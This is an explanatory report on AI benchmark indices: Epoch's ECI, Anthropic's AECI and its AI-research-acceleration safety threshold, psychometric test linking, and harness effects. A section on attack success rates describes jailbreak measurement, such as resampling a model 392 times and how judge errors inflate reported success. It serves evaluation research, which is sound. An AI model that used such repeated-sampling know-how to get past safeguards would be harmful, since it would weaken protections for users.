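A single rating per model needs few data points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuild tried to estimate four abilities per model from the same sort of table, because people easily solve some abstract puzzles that AI models fail, while models beat people on graduate science questions. With about six scores for each test-taker, repeated runs of the fit converged on different answers.

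The lab added two assumptions to fix this. It required human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and it favored fits in which each new model in a family was better than the one before. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on what the four abilities were, and the fit predicted left-out scores better. But four of the ten still placed the human groups differently, so some forecasts of when AI would overtake people shifted by months or years.

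The risk is clearest for one of the four abilities, performance on older question-answering tests. No recent leading model had been run on the tests that define this ability. These models' ratings came from the assumption that new models improve on old ones, so using the ratings as evidence of improvement would be circular. The lab recognized this and left the ability out of its forecasts.

### Estimates used as inputs

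One of the 32 outside leaderboards in Epoch AI's index is itself the output of a statistical model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It uses the curve to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

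Some of the task lengths are also estimates. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on 148 of their 169 tasks. For the other 21, researchers estimated how long a person would need. These imputed times can affect a model's time horizon, which can affect its ECI rating.

The effect on any one rating is probably small. If the estimated times near the top of the range were double the true times, the strongest models' horizons could be up to double their true length. When Epoch AI launched the index, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about 5 ECI points. For a model with seven equally weighted scores, an error equivalent to about 5 ECI points in one score would change the rating by less than a point.

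Using the time horizon as an input does more harm when someone wants to check the index. Ho and colleagues found a close linear relationship between their ratings and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). They treated this as a way to make an abstract scale meaningful. Repeating the comparison with today's index would partly compare METR's figures with themselves.

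Some analysts have added further steps. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes values from a plot of Anthropic's own version of the index and converts them into time horizons for two Claude models. Any error in the benchmark scores, the index, the reading of the plot or the conversion carries into the final number, which looks like an ordinary METR result.

### The cyber version

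The general index contains almost no tests of computer attack skills, so the cyber index is separate. Epoch AI first built the cyber index in June 2026 to judge whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was overhyped. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a larger version that adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set. Epoch AI fits all the benchmarks together, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber results alone.

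A model needs only two results to get a rating on one of these specialised scales, and some models have a cyber rating but no general one. The intervals deserve caution when there are so few scores. Epoch AI calculates them by repeatedly drawing a random sample from each model's results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rating. With two results, a quarter of the samples contain only the first and another quarter only the second. The interval therefore runs roughly from the rating based on one test to the rating based on the other, plus some allowance for uncertainty about the tests themselves. If the two agree, the interval is narrow, even though two tests are very little evidence about a model's ability to attack computers.

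The scale is also unsuitable for measuring how fast cyber skills are growing, because Epoch AI rescales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A sudden jump by one model would still be visible.

### Anthropic's version and its safety threshold

The Mythos Preview system card introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's method. The fit uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Each reasoning setting counts as a separate model, and Anthropic tracks progress using the highest-rated setting. This is better than taking the maximum on every benchmark because the ratings average out much of the noise before Anthropic chooses a setting.

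AECI values are not comparable with Epoch AI's, although both scales set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The two scales use different benchmarks, and few models and tests link the internal half of Anthropic's table to the external half. An error in those shared results could raise or lower Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's.

The values don't even match from one system card to the next. Anthropic published the first set below with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic published the second with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September:

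| Model | July rating | September rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (67 benchmarks) | 159.46 (97 benchmarks) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (40 benchmarks) | 160.73 (64 benchmarks) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not included | 161.98 (46 benchmarks) |

Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points in the September column, but comparing its new rating with Opus 5's July rating would put Opus 5 slightly ahead. Anthropic refits the whole index each time and tells readers that the values will change. Added results may also have contributed to the changes, since both older models gained about two dozen or more between the two cards. The newest model usually has the fewest results when people most want to know how good it is.

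Anthropic's intervals are wide (158.20 to 169.00 for Mythos 5.1), but they may still be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. However, any two of those samples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items produces only about half the spread that drawing an entirely new set of similar items would. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the intervals understate how much the rating depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic names as its greatest uncertainty.

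Anthropic uses the index to help judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or if automation dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The index is mainly useful for ruling out such an acceleration, because AI can't be causing capabilities to grow faster if their growth hasn't sped up. If it has, Anthropic needs to find out why.

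In April the index showed faster growth. Anthropic split the trend at three points, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly for reasons outside the index. Staff who used Mythos Preview every day did not think it was close to replacing senior researchers, and Anthropic traced the gains to human research through interviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk as low, though with less confidence than before. By September Anthropic was treating the April jump as a one-off that had raised the whole trend line.

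METR reached a less reassuring view after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier ratings were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

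A threshold of doubling sits in the middle of that range, so whether Anthropic has reached it depends more on the threshold's wording than on the index. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes that since July 2026 Anthropic has only had to "observe or expect" a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

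Anthropic's system card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, still did not apply the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. An index of past scores can't directly confirm or refute a judgement about future models.

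### Running every test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, avoids most of these problems by running the tests itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that averages nine evaluations with fixed weights. If one result is missing, the company has to change the weights, estimate the score or wait.

It has estimated scores in the past, and labelled some older scores as estimates. Once somebody copies an estimate into a spreadsheet without its label, it looks like a measurement. A column that records how each score was obtained would keep that information with the data.

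The company currently tests all models under the same conditions, and its software retries a failed request up to 30 times. Staff review any requests that still fail, and the company does not publish results spoiled by persistent connection failures.

Smaller failures can still count as zeros within a test. If every available service for a proprietary model blocks a question, the model's score may fall, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software tasks, a task that ends in an error scores zero. The score therefore doesn't separate inability from refusal or technical trouble, though this may be reasonable for a customer who wants the work done.

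Artificial Analysis also differs from Epoch AI in how it treats old ratings. One of its nine tests, AA-Briefcase, ranks models by comparing their work in pairs, so a model's rating depends on which models it is compared with. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index. Published ratings therefore don't change, but two models' ratings may be based on comparisons with different sets of models. Epoch AI instead lets old ratings change so that all its ratings stay consistent with each other.

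Testing every model on every benchmark costs money and requires access to the models. A fixed suite also goes out of date as models improve, and replacing it breaks the comparison with older results. An index like Epoch AI's can cover several years and hundreds of models because it doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark.

### Silence in safety indices

Epoch AI's method does not penalise a developer for withholding a result. Suppose a model has five scores with about equal influence, and four imply a rating of 150 while the fifth implies 140. Its overall rating would be about 148. If the developer withholds the poor score, the rating rises to 150. The interval around the rating gets a little wider, but most readers look at the rating itself.

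There is a good argument for counting a missing score against a developer, at least when the developer has the result and could easily publish it. Suppose five companies have run the same safeguard test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If readers assume that a silent company is average, at 50, the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of those still silent is now 30, so the company with 50 publishes too, and then the one with 30. Only the company with 10 stays silent, so readers can infer that it scored lowest. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of their goods. An index that replaces a blank with an average stops this process at the first step and gives the worst company a score of 50.

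The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, puts some pressure on companies to disclose information. A panel of experts grades companies on their public documents and their answers to a questionnaire, so a missing document counts as evidence about the company. In the summer 2025 edition, for example, OpenAI was the only company credited with publishing its full whistleblowing policy. This approach works well for documents because anybody can check whether a company has published one.

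Attack success rates and other test scores are harder to treat this way. A low mark for a missing result may penalise a small company that never ran the test, or a new model that nobody has had time to attack. Readers would also be unable to tell a model that failed from one whose developer reported nothing. MLCommons, an industry consortium, avoids this problem in AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It tests each system it grades on a common set of prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, so graded systems have no missing results, though systems outside the programme have no grade.

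A fair penalty for not publishing a result would keep disclosure separate from performance. An index's publishers could leave the company's test score blank, give it a low mark for openness, and show how far its overall grade would fall if the missing result were as bad as possible. This would avoid inventing a score and give companies with good results a reason to publish them.

Outside testing can replace some missing disclosures, but only for models that outsiders can access. Epoch AI, for example, has no results of its own for models that companies use only internally. Developers may also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what is missing and who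 withheld it.

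## When scores from different tests can share one scale

Scores from different tests can meaningfully share one scale only if they are commensurable, that is, if they measure the same quantity on a scale where differences have a definite meaning. A computer can fit an index to any set of scores, even scores from a reading test and a chemistry test, and the ratings will look as orderly as any others. Educational testers have worked on this problem for about a century because universities and governments want to compare people who took different tests.

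### Grades of linking

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents said statisticians could link existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether that would work. The Council published its answer in 1999 as *Uncommon Measures*.

Linking means converting scores from one test to the scale of another. The result is an estimate whose quality depends on how alike the tests are, unlike a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is exact. *Technical Aspects of Links*, a chapter of a 1999 National Research Council report, describes four grades of linking, drawing on work by the psychometricians Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn.

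| Grade | When testers use it | What it permits | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms of one test, built to the same specification and given under the same conditions | Using either score in place of the other | Two sets of questions from one pool, run with the same harness and judge |
| Calibration | Tests of the same subject that differ in length or difficulty | Comparing test-takers on a common scale, with more error for the less reliable test | Estimating a full-test score from part of the test, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
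| Projection | Tests that may measure different things, taken by the same group | Predicting one score from the other, in one direction only | Predicting a model's missing result from its results on other benchmarks |
| Moderation | Different tests taken by different groups | Very general comparisons | Treating the top tenth of two leaderboards as equally good |

Moderation can also rest on judgement, as when experts decide that two exam boards' top grades are equivalent. Similarly, a panel could decide that one AI company's "high" level of cyber risk matches another's.

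The difference between equating and projection is easiest to see in the formulas. Let μ stand for the average score on a test and s for its standard deviation. To equate test X to test Y, testers can match the averages and the spreads:

y = μ_Y + (s_Y / s_X)(x − μ_X).

To project, they use regression, which brings in the correlation ρ between the tests:

y = μ_Y + ρ(s_Y / s_X)(x − μ_X).

If ρ is 0.8, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on X gets a projected score on Y only 1.6 standard deviations above average. Projecting that score back to X gives 1.28, not the original 2. Projected scores are therefore closer to the average than the scores they are based on. This is correct for a best guess, but in a column that mixes projected and measured scores, a very strong model will tend to look weaker if its score is projected.

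Projection also leaves more uncertainty than people expect when the correlation is high. The typical error is √(1 − ρ²) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 60% of the original spread and 0.98 still leaves 20%. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reports a rule of thumb that two different tests, such as the SAT and ACT college admission tests in the US, should have a correlation of at least 0.866 if a table is to line up their scores. At that correlation, projection removes half the uncertainty.

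### What interchangeable scores require

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists five requirements for equating tests and studies what happens when tests fall short of equating. The tests must measure the same thing, and do so equally reliably. The conversion of scores from test X to test Y must be the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X. Test-takers at every level of ability must have no reason to prefer one test. Calculating the conversion from a different group of test-takers must give the same result. Moses adds identical conditions of administration, which for AI would mean the same harness, budget and judge. He treats the whole list as an ideal that real tests never quite meet.

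*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the list, treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. But testers have an old argument for requiring it. A weak candidate who can choose between two tests should take the less reliable one, because it offers a better chance of a lucky score. Students rarely get that choice, but AI developers decide which benchmarks to run and which results to publish.

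The last requirement, population invariance, is the most useful in practice because evaluators can check it. They calculate the link separately for different groups and see whether the results agree. For AI, the groups might be different developers' models, or models with and without extended reasoning. A high correlation between the tests doesn't guarantee that the links will agree. According to Moses, links between the average scores of school districts on different tests varied from state to state even where the correlation was 0.98 or higher.

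The National Research Council found similar failures in earlier studies. One team linked a North Carolina test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of pupils' attainment. The link predicted the statewide average with only modest error, but the team had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. This bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because it affects every member of a group in the same direction. In another study, covering four states, the 95% interval around an individual pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations.

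The National Research Council concluded that a single scale for all the state and commercial tests was "not feasible", and that linking fewer tests would help little unless they were very similar in content, format and use. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, had already cautioned against believing that statistical methods could make all tests comparable. The Council did find successes. In the early 1970s, for example, researchers linked eight reading tests reasonably well by giving pairs of tests to 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils, but the tests had changed by the time the researchers published their results.

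Links can also go out of date while the tests stay the same. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat faster on the state's own test, which had consequences for schools, than on NAEP, which had none. As teaching matched the state test more closely, each new year of pupils found that test easier, so an old link would have overstated how well they would do on NAEP. Developers can tune their models to a public AI benchmark much more directly than teachers can tune lessons to a test, so a link between a public benchmark and a private one could go out of date quickly.

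Congress had asked the Council about individual pupils' scores, and each row of an AI score table likewise describes one model. Individual scores are harder to link than averages, because a link good enough to describe average progress across a hundred models may still be badly wrong about a particular model.

### A link through three anchor models

School testers often link two tests through an anchor test that both groups of pupils take. AI evaluators can more easily use anchor models, which they run under both harnesses, because a model doesn't get tired or remember the first sitting. Suppose they run models F, G and H on the same test with two harnesses. They have run model J only with Harness 2, where it scored 58, and they want to know what it would score with Harness 1. Here are two ways the results could turn out:

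| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2, constant offset | Harness 2, varying offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 46 (+6) | 41 (+1) |
| G | 50 | 56 (+6) | 64 (+14) |
| H | 60 | 66 (+6) | 63 (+3) |
| J | unknown | 58 | 58 |

With the constant offset, the evaluators subtract 6 and give J a score of 52. They could also correct for a harness that stretches the scale. If the three anchors had scored 42, 56 and 70 with Harness 2, its scores would be 1.4 times as spread out, and the equating formula would give J a score of 51.4.

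The varying offset also averages 6, so subtracting it again gives 52, but this estimate is nearly useless. J's score should be 57 if the harness shifts it as much as it shifts F's, and 44 if it shifts it as much as G's. If we treat the three anchors as a random sample of models with normally distributed offsets, the 95% interval for J's score is about 52 ± 35.

A more elaborate formula wouldn't fix this, because G beats H by one point with Harness 2 but loses by ten with Harness 1. Any formula that converts higher Harness 2 scores into higher Harness 1 scores would still put G ahead. The evaluators would have to find out why G gained so much with Harness 2, perhaps because its developer trained it on the tool format that harness uses, and whether J has the same advantage. Running J with Harness 1 would usually be easier.

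On a test of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the offsets could differ by several points by chance even if the harness affected every model equally. Repeated runs of the anchors help to separate chance from real differences in the harness's effect. One anchor gives an offset but no way to check it. A link with both a shift and a stretch always fits two anchors perfectly, so at least three are needed to reveal a problem with it.

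### Connecting the whole table

Most tables have many more tests and harnesses than this, and few models have scores under all of them. Such a table can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each model and each test, and a line joining each model to every test it has a score on. A test run under two harnesses gets two dots. The ratings are comparable only if every dot can be reached from every other by following the lines.

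Scores from different tests can't share one scale if the table falls into two groups with no model or test in common. The Rasch model's predictions depend only on θ − δ, the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in one group therefore raises that group's ratings relative to the other's without changing any predicted score. More data within the groups wouldn't show which set of ratings is right. Fitting software may still print a single list, because many programs pull estimates towards a default value, but the default then determines how the groups compare.

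A single shared model is technically enough to connect the groups, but every comparison between them then depends on how that model happened to perform. Errors also build up along a chain of links. If each link has an independent error of about 3 points, four links in a row have an error of about 6 points. If each link instead overestimates scores by 2 points, the four together overestimate them by 8.

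School testers deal with this by using redundant links. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's makers linked each new form to four old ones, as Moses describes, which made the scale less dependent on any one link and helped them spot bad ones. AI evaluators could do the same by keeping several anchor models from different developers and rerunning them whenever they change a test suite or harness. The anchors should also cover the range where the link will be used. In one study in the National Research Council's review, a link between state tests and NAEP was accurate enough to estimate state averages but was off by about 0.3 standard deviations near the bottom of the scale. For AI, the link is more likely to be weak at the top, because no older model can serve as an anchor above the previous best score.

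### Conditions for comparing attack success rates

Two studies can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates because they define success differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the rate a study reports from the quantity that rate should estimate. Three-year survival on one drug is not comparable with two-year survival on another, however many patients were in the trial. The researchers argue that red-teamers, who attack AI systems to find weaknesses, routinely make such comparisons.

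They argue that a comparison is sound only if the rates estimate the same target quantity and use the same criterion of success, and the judge's errors do not differ between the systems.

**The target quantity** covers which harmful requests the attacker makes, what the attacker may do, and how many tries count as one attempt. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate against Llama 2 13B Chat for their method, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for a rival method that adds a specially built string of text to the prompt. But they allowed their own method 392 responses per request and the rival method only one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times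 each at a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge.

An overall one-try rate isn't enough to calculate a fifty-try rate. One model might have a 2% chance of giving in to any request on each try, while another always gives in to 2% of requests and never to the rest. Both have a one-try rate of 2%, but after fifty tries the first model's rate is 64% and the second's is still 2%. To fill a gap in a fifty-try column, an evaluator would need success rates for individual requests.

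Test procedures don't have to be identical for their scores to share a scale. CAISI's jailbreak results for two models may come from different attacks but can still measure the same quantity, the success rate of whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best against each model. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different procedures for English and French but one definition of toxicity.

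**The criterion of success** is often flawed because of the requests chosen. The comparison of 17 attacks used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Answering the harmless prompts is useful, but it worsens a model's safety score.

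**The judge** can then distort a rate even when the target and the criterion match. Let p be the true share of responses that meet the criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Out of all responses, the judge correctly marks TPR × p and wrongly marks FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the rate that the study will report on average:

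observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Solving for p turns this into a correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction works only if the judge is better than chance, so that TPR is greater than FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe, with a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits those figures:

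| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Observed rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| Corrected rate | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

People therefore have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each system, because neither the judge's overall accuracy nor its error rates on another system are enough to correct the scores. For example, applying System 1's error rates to System 2 gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 0.60. The correction also makes the estimate less precise, since dividing by 0.60 makes the sampling error two-thirds larger, before counting any uncertainty about the error rates.

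If the judge makes the same errors on both systems, the scores rank the systems correctly on average but understate the gap between them. With System 2's error rates, true rates of 10% and 30% would appear as 36% and 48%, so a threefold difference in safety would look like a 1.3-fold difference.

The formula applies to single tries. When an attacker gets many tries, the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If the judge's errors were independent, wrongly counting 1% of refusals as successes would give an attacker with 392 tries a 98% success rate, even if the model refused every time.

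Judges do treat systems differently in practice. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Still, a very large gap between systems can reflect a real difference in safety even when the judge is imperfect. For two equally safe systems to show attack success rates of 2% and 90%, the judge would have to miss most of the successes on one or wrongly flag most of the failures on the other. Some red-teaming doesn't need a rate, because a single confirmed success proves that an attack exists.

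### Whether one number can stand for several abilities

Better judging won't help if the index combines uncorrelated abilities. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, found that the strongest pattern in the scores was general capability, with some models doing better than others on almost every benchmark. The second strongest was being good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same overall rating can therefore have quite different strengths.

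The problem is much worse when the scale also includes people. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, the leading models beat every group of people on scientific knowledge but beat only average people on abstract puzzles. A single number cannot show that the models are above experts on the first and below them on the second. The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores far better than a one-axis version fitted to the same data. Because those data included the human results and the puzzles that people find easy, this is weaker evidence against using one number to compare AI models with each other.

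*The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) points out that equating doesn't require every question to measure the same single ability, but the total scores must measure the same thing, "even if it is a complex one". For example, two mathematics exams that each mix algebra with geometry can be comparable if the mixture is the same.

The tables for converting between ACT and SAT scores differ for men and women. Moses attributes much of this difference to the weight given to mathematics, which made up 25% of one commonly linked ACT total and 50% of the corresponding SAT total.

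When an index is built from an incomplete table, each model's rating is based on a different mix of tests. If one model has only coding results and another has mostly mathematics results, their ratings measure different things. The case for a shared scale is therefore strong for Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every model, and weaker for Epoch AI. It is very weak for alignment and safeguards, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also answer fewer harmless ones.

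### Whether index points are equal

People also use indices to measure how fast AI is improving, which requires each point on the scale to represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure of AI capability has this property.

Lewis first objects to the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's index. Under the logistic formula, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes when they introduced the method, and the two fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis concedes that the choice matters little for the broad picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so a different curve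 would mostly change the small gaps between them.

Lewis thinks the changing set of benchmarks is a bigger problem. When scores on new benchmarks climb quickly, either the models have improved a lot or the benchmarks are more sensitive to small improvements. Fitting a curve to the scores can distinguish these explanations only if we assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 were on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. The apparent acceleration in 2024 could partly reflect this change in the benchmarks, though he calls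 his evidence far from conclusive.

METR's time horizons have real units, but they have the same difficulty if one reads them as amounts of capability, because nothing in the data shows whether to measure progress in minutes or in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was also about 1.3 doublings, which sounds far more ordinary.

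According to Lewis, Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with its index, but holds that the index is linear in capability and that a change in its trend reflects a real change in pace. CAISI has a stronger defence for its simpler scale, because the Rasch model gives all tasks the same steepness, so equal gaps in rating always mean the same change in the odds of success. Lewis agrees that this produces a true interval scale, but says it measures success on test questions, which may not rise in proportion to the ability people care about. The advantage also disappears if tasks differ in steepness, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on all eight of their safety tests.

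Psychometricians have long faced this problem. Moses quotes Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who in 1968 defended treating test scores as equal intervals by arguing that the resulting scale should be judged by its usefulness. One commenter on Lewis's essay made a similar argument from physics, saying that even temperature took many years to settle and that scientists keep checking whether a model is useful for their purpose.

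Only some uses of an index require equal intervals. Imputing a score doesn't, because the formula converts the rating back into a percentage, which evaluators can compare with a real result. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months doesn't either, because it comes from matching the model with an earlier one and using that model's release date. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's ratings had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before does depend on equal intervals. The true acceleration was smaller if a point near the top of the scale represents less improvement than a point lower down, and larger if it represents more.

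## Experiments that change only the harness or the judge

Using anchor models to link results works only if a new harness or judge changes every model's score in a similar way. Researchers can test this by running the same models on the same tasks and changing only the harness or the judge.

### Coding harnesses

Reported harness effects are often large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

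Most such comparisons run each combination once, although agents rarely get the same result twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. A harness can also score badly because it was poorly connected to the benchmark. In another study the paper cites, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

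Liu and Han compared switching the harness with running the same one again. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 of the other tasks. On the hard tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse, and so did repeating the run. Switching the model changed 26%.

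No harness was consistently best. These are the first-run scores on the larger set (Claude Opus 5.5's are for 391 tasks):

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 71.5 | 66.6 |

The models rank in the same order under every harness, but a table that mixed harnesses could get the order wrong. Qwen3.8 scores 3.5 to 8.5 points higher than Qwen3.6 when both use the same harness. It would appear to score 1.4 points lower if its result came from OpenCode and Qwen3.6's came from mini-SWE-agent.

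OpenCode's low score with Qwen3.8 probably comes from its limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. On this task set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and all but one of them failed. Liu and Han count this as an effect of the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also treats output limits and retry rules as parts of the harness, while holding the model version, the serving software and the time limit fixed.

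On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent over two runs. It ranked second of seven with OpenCode and fourth with mini-SWE-agent. However, 45 tasks are too few to settle most comparisons. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

A single run can give a misleading comparison of harnesses, even with 445 tasks. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. *When Agents Fail* (2026) guards against this problem by running every task four times for each combination of model and harness.

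Model rankings were also stable in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in all three harness settings. Switching harness changed a model's best score over three runs by at most 0.035, but its average over those runs by up to 0.055. Reporting only the best run can therefore hide the fact that a harness makes a model less reliable.

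### Prompts, token limits and hosts

A prompt can change a model's score without helping it solve the problems. The Z.ai prompt behind the 5–10% difference in CAISI's mathematics scores only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI doesn't say whether it gave the other models the same prompt. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on all three tests, so a prompt that helped only one of them would determine which scored higher.

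CAISI also notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests differences in system prompts, scaffolding and token budgets as the likely reasons. Because all three differ at once, the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

There is little controlled evidence on token limits. The Lyptus Research study found a large effect on GPT-5.3 Codex, but a result for one model can't show whether the ranking would change. Liu and Han ran a smaller test on 73 tasks where OpenCode had hit its response limit. With a higher limit, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement supports their explanation, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

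The hosting company also affects results, as Epoch AI's comparison showed. CAISI warns that tests run through a developer's or another company's service could give different results from tests on CAISI's own servers, especially for security and safeguards. One possible reason is that a hosting company can add its own filters.

### Scaffolds on safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on alignment and safeguard scores. Gringras ran six models on four tests covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses.

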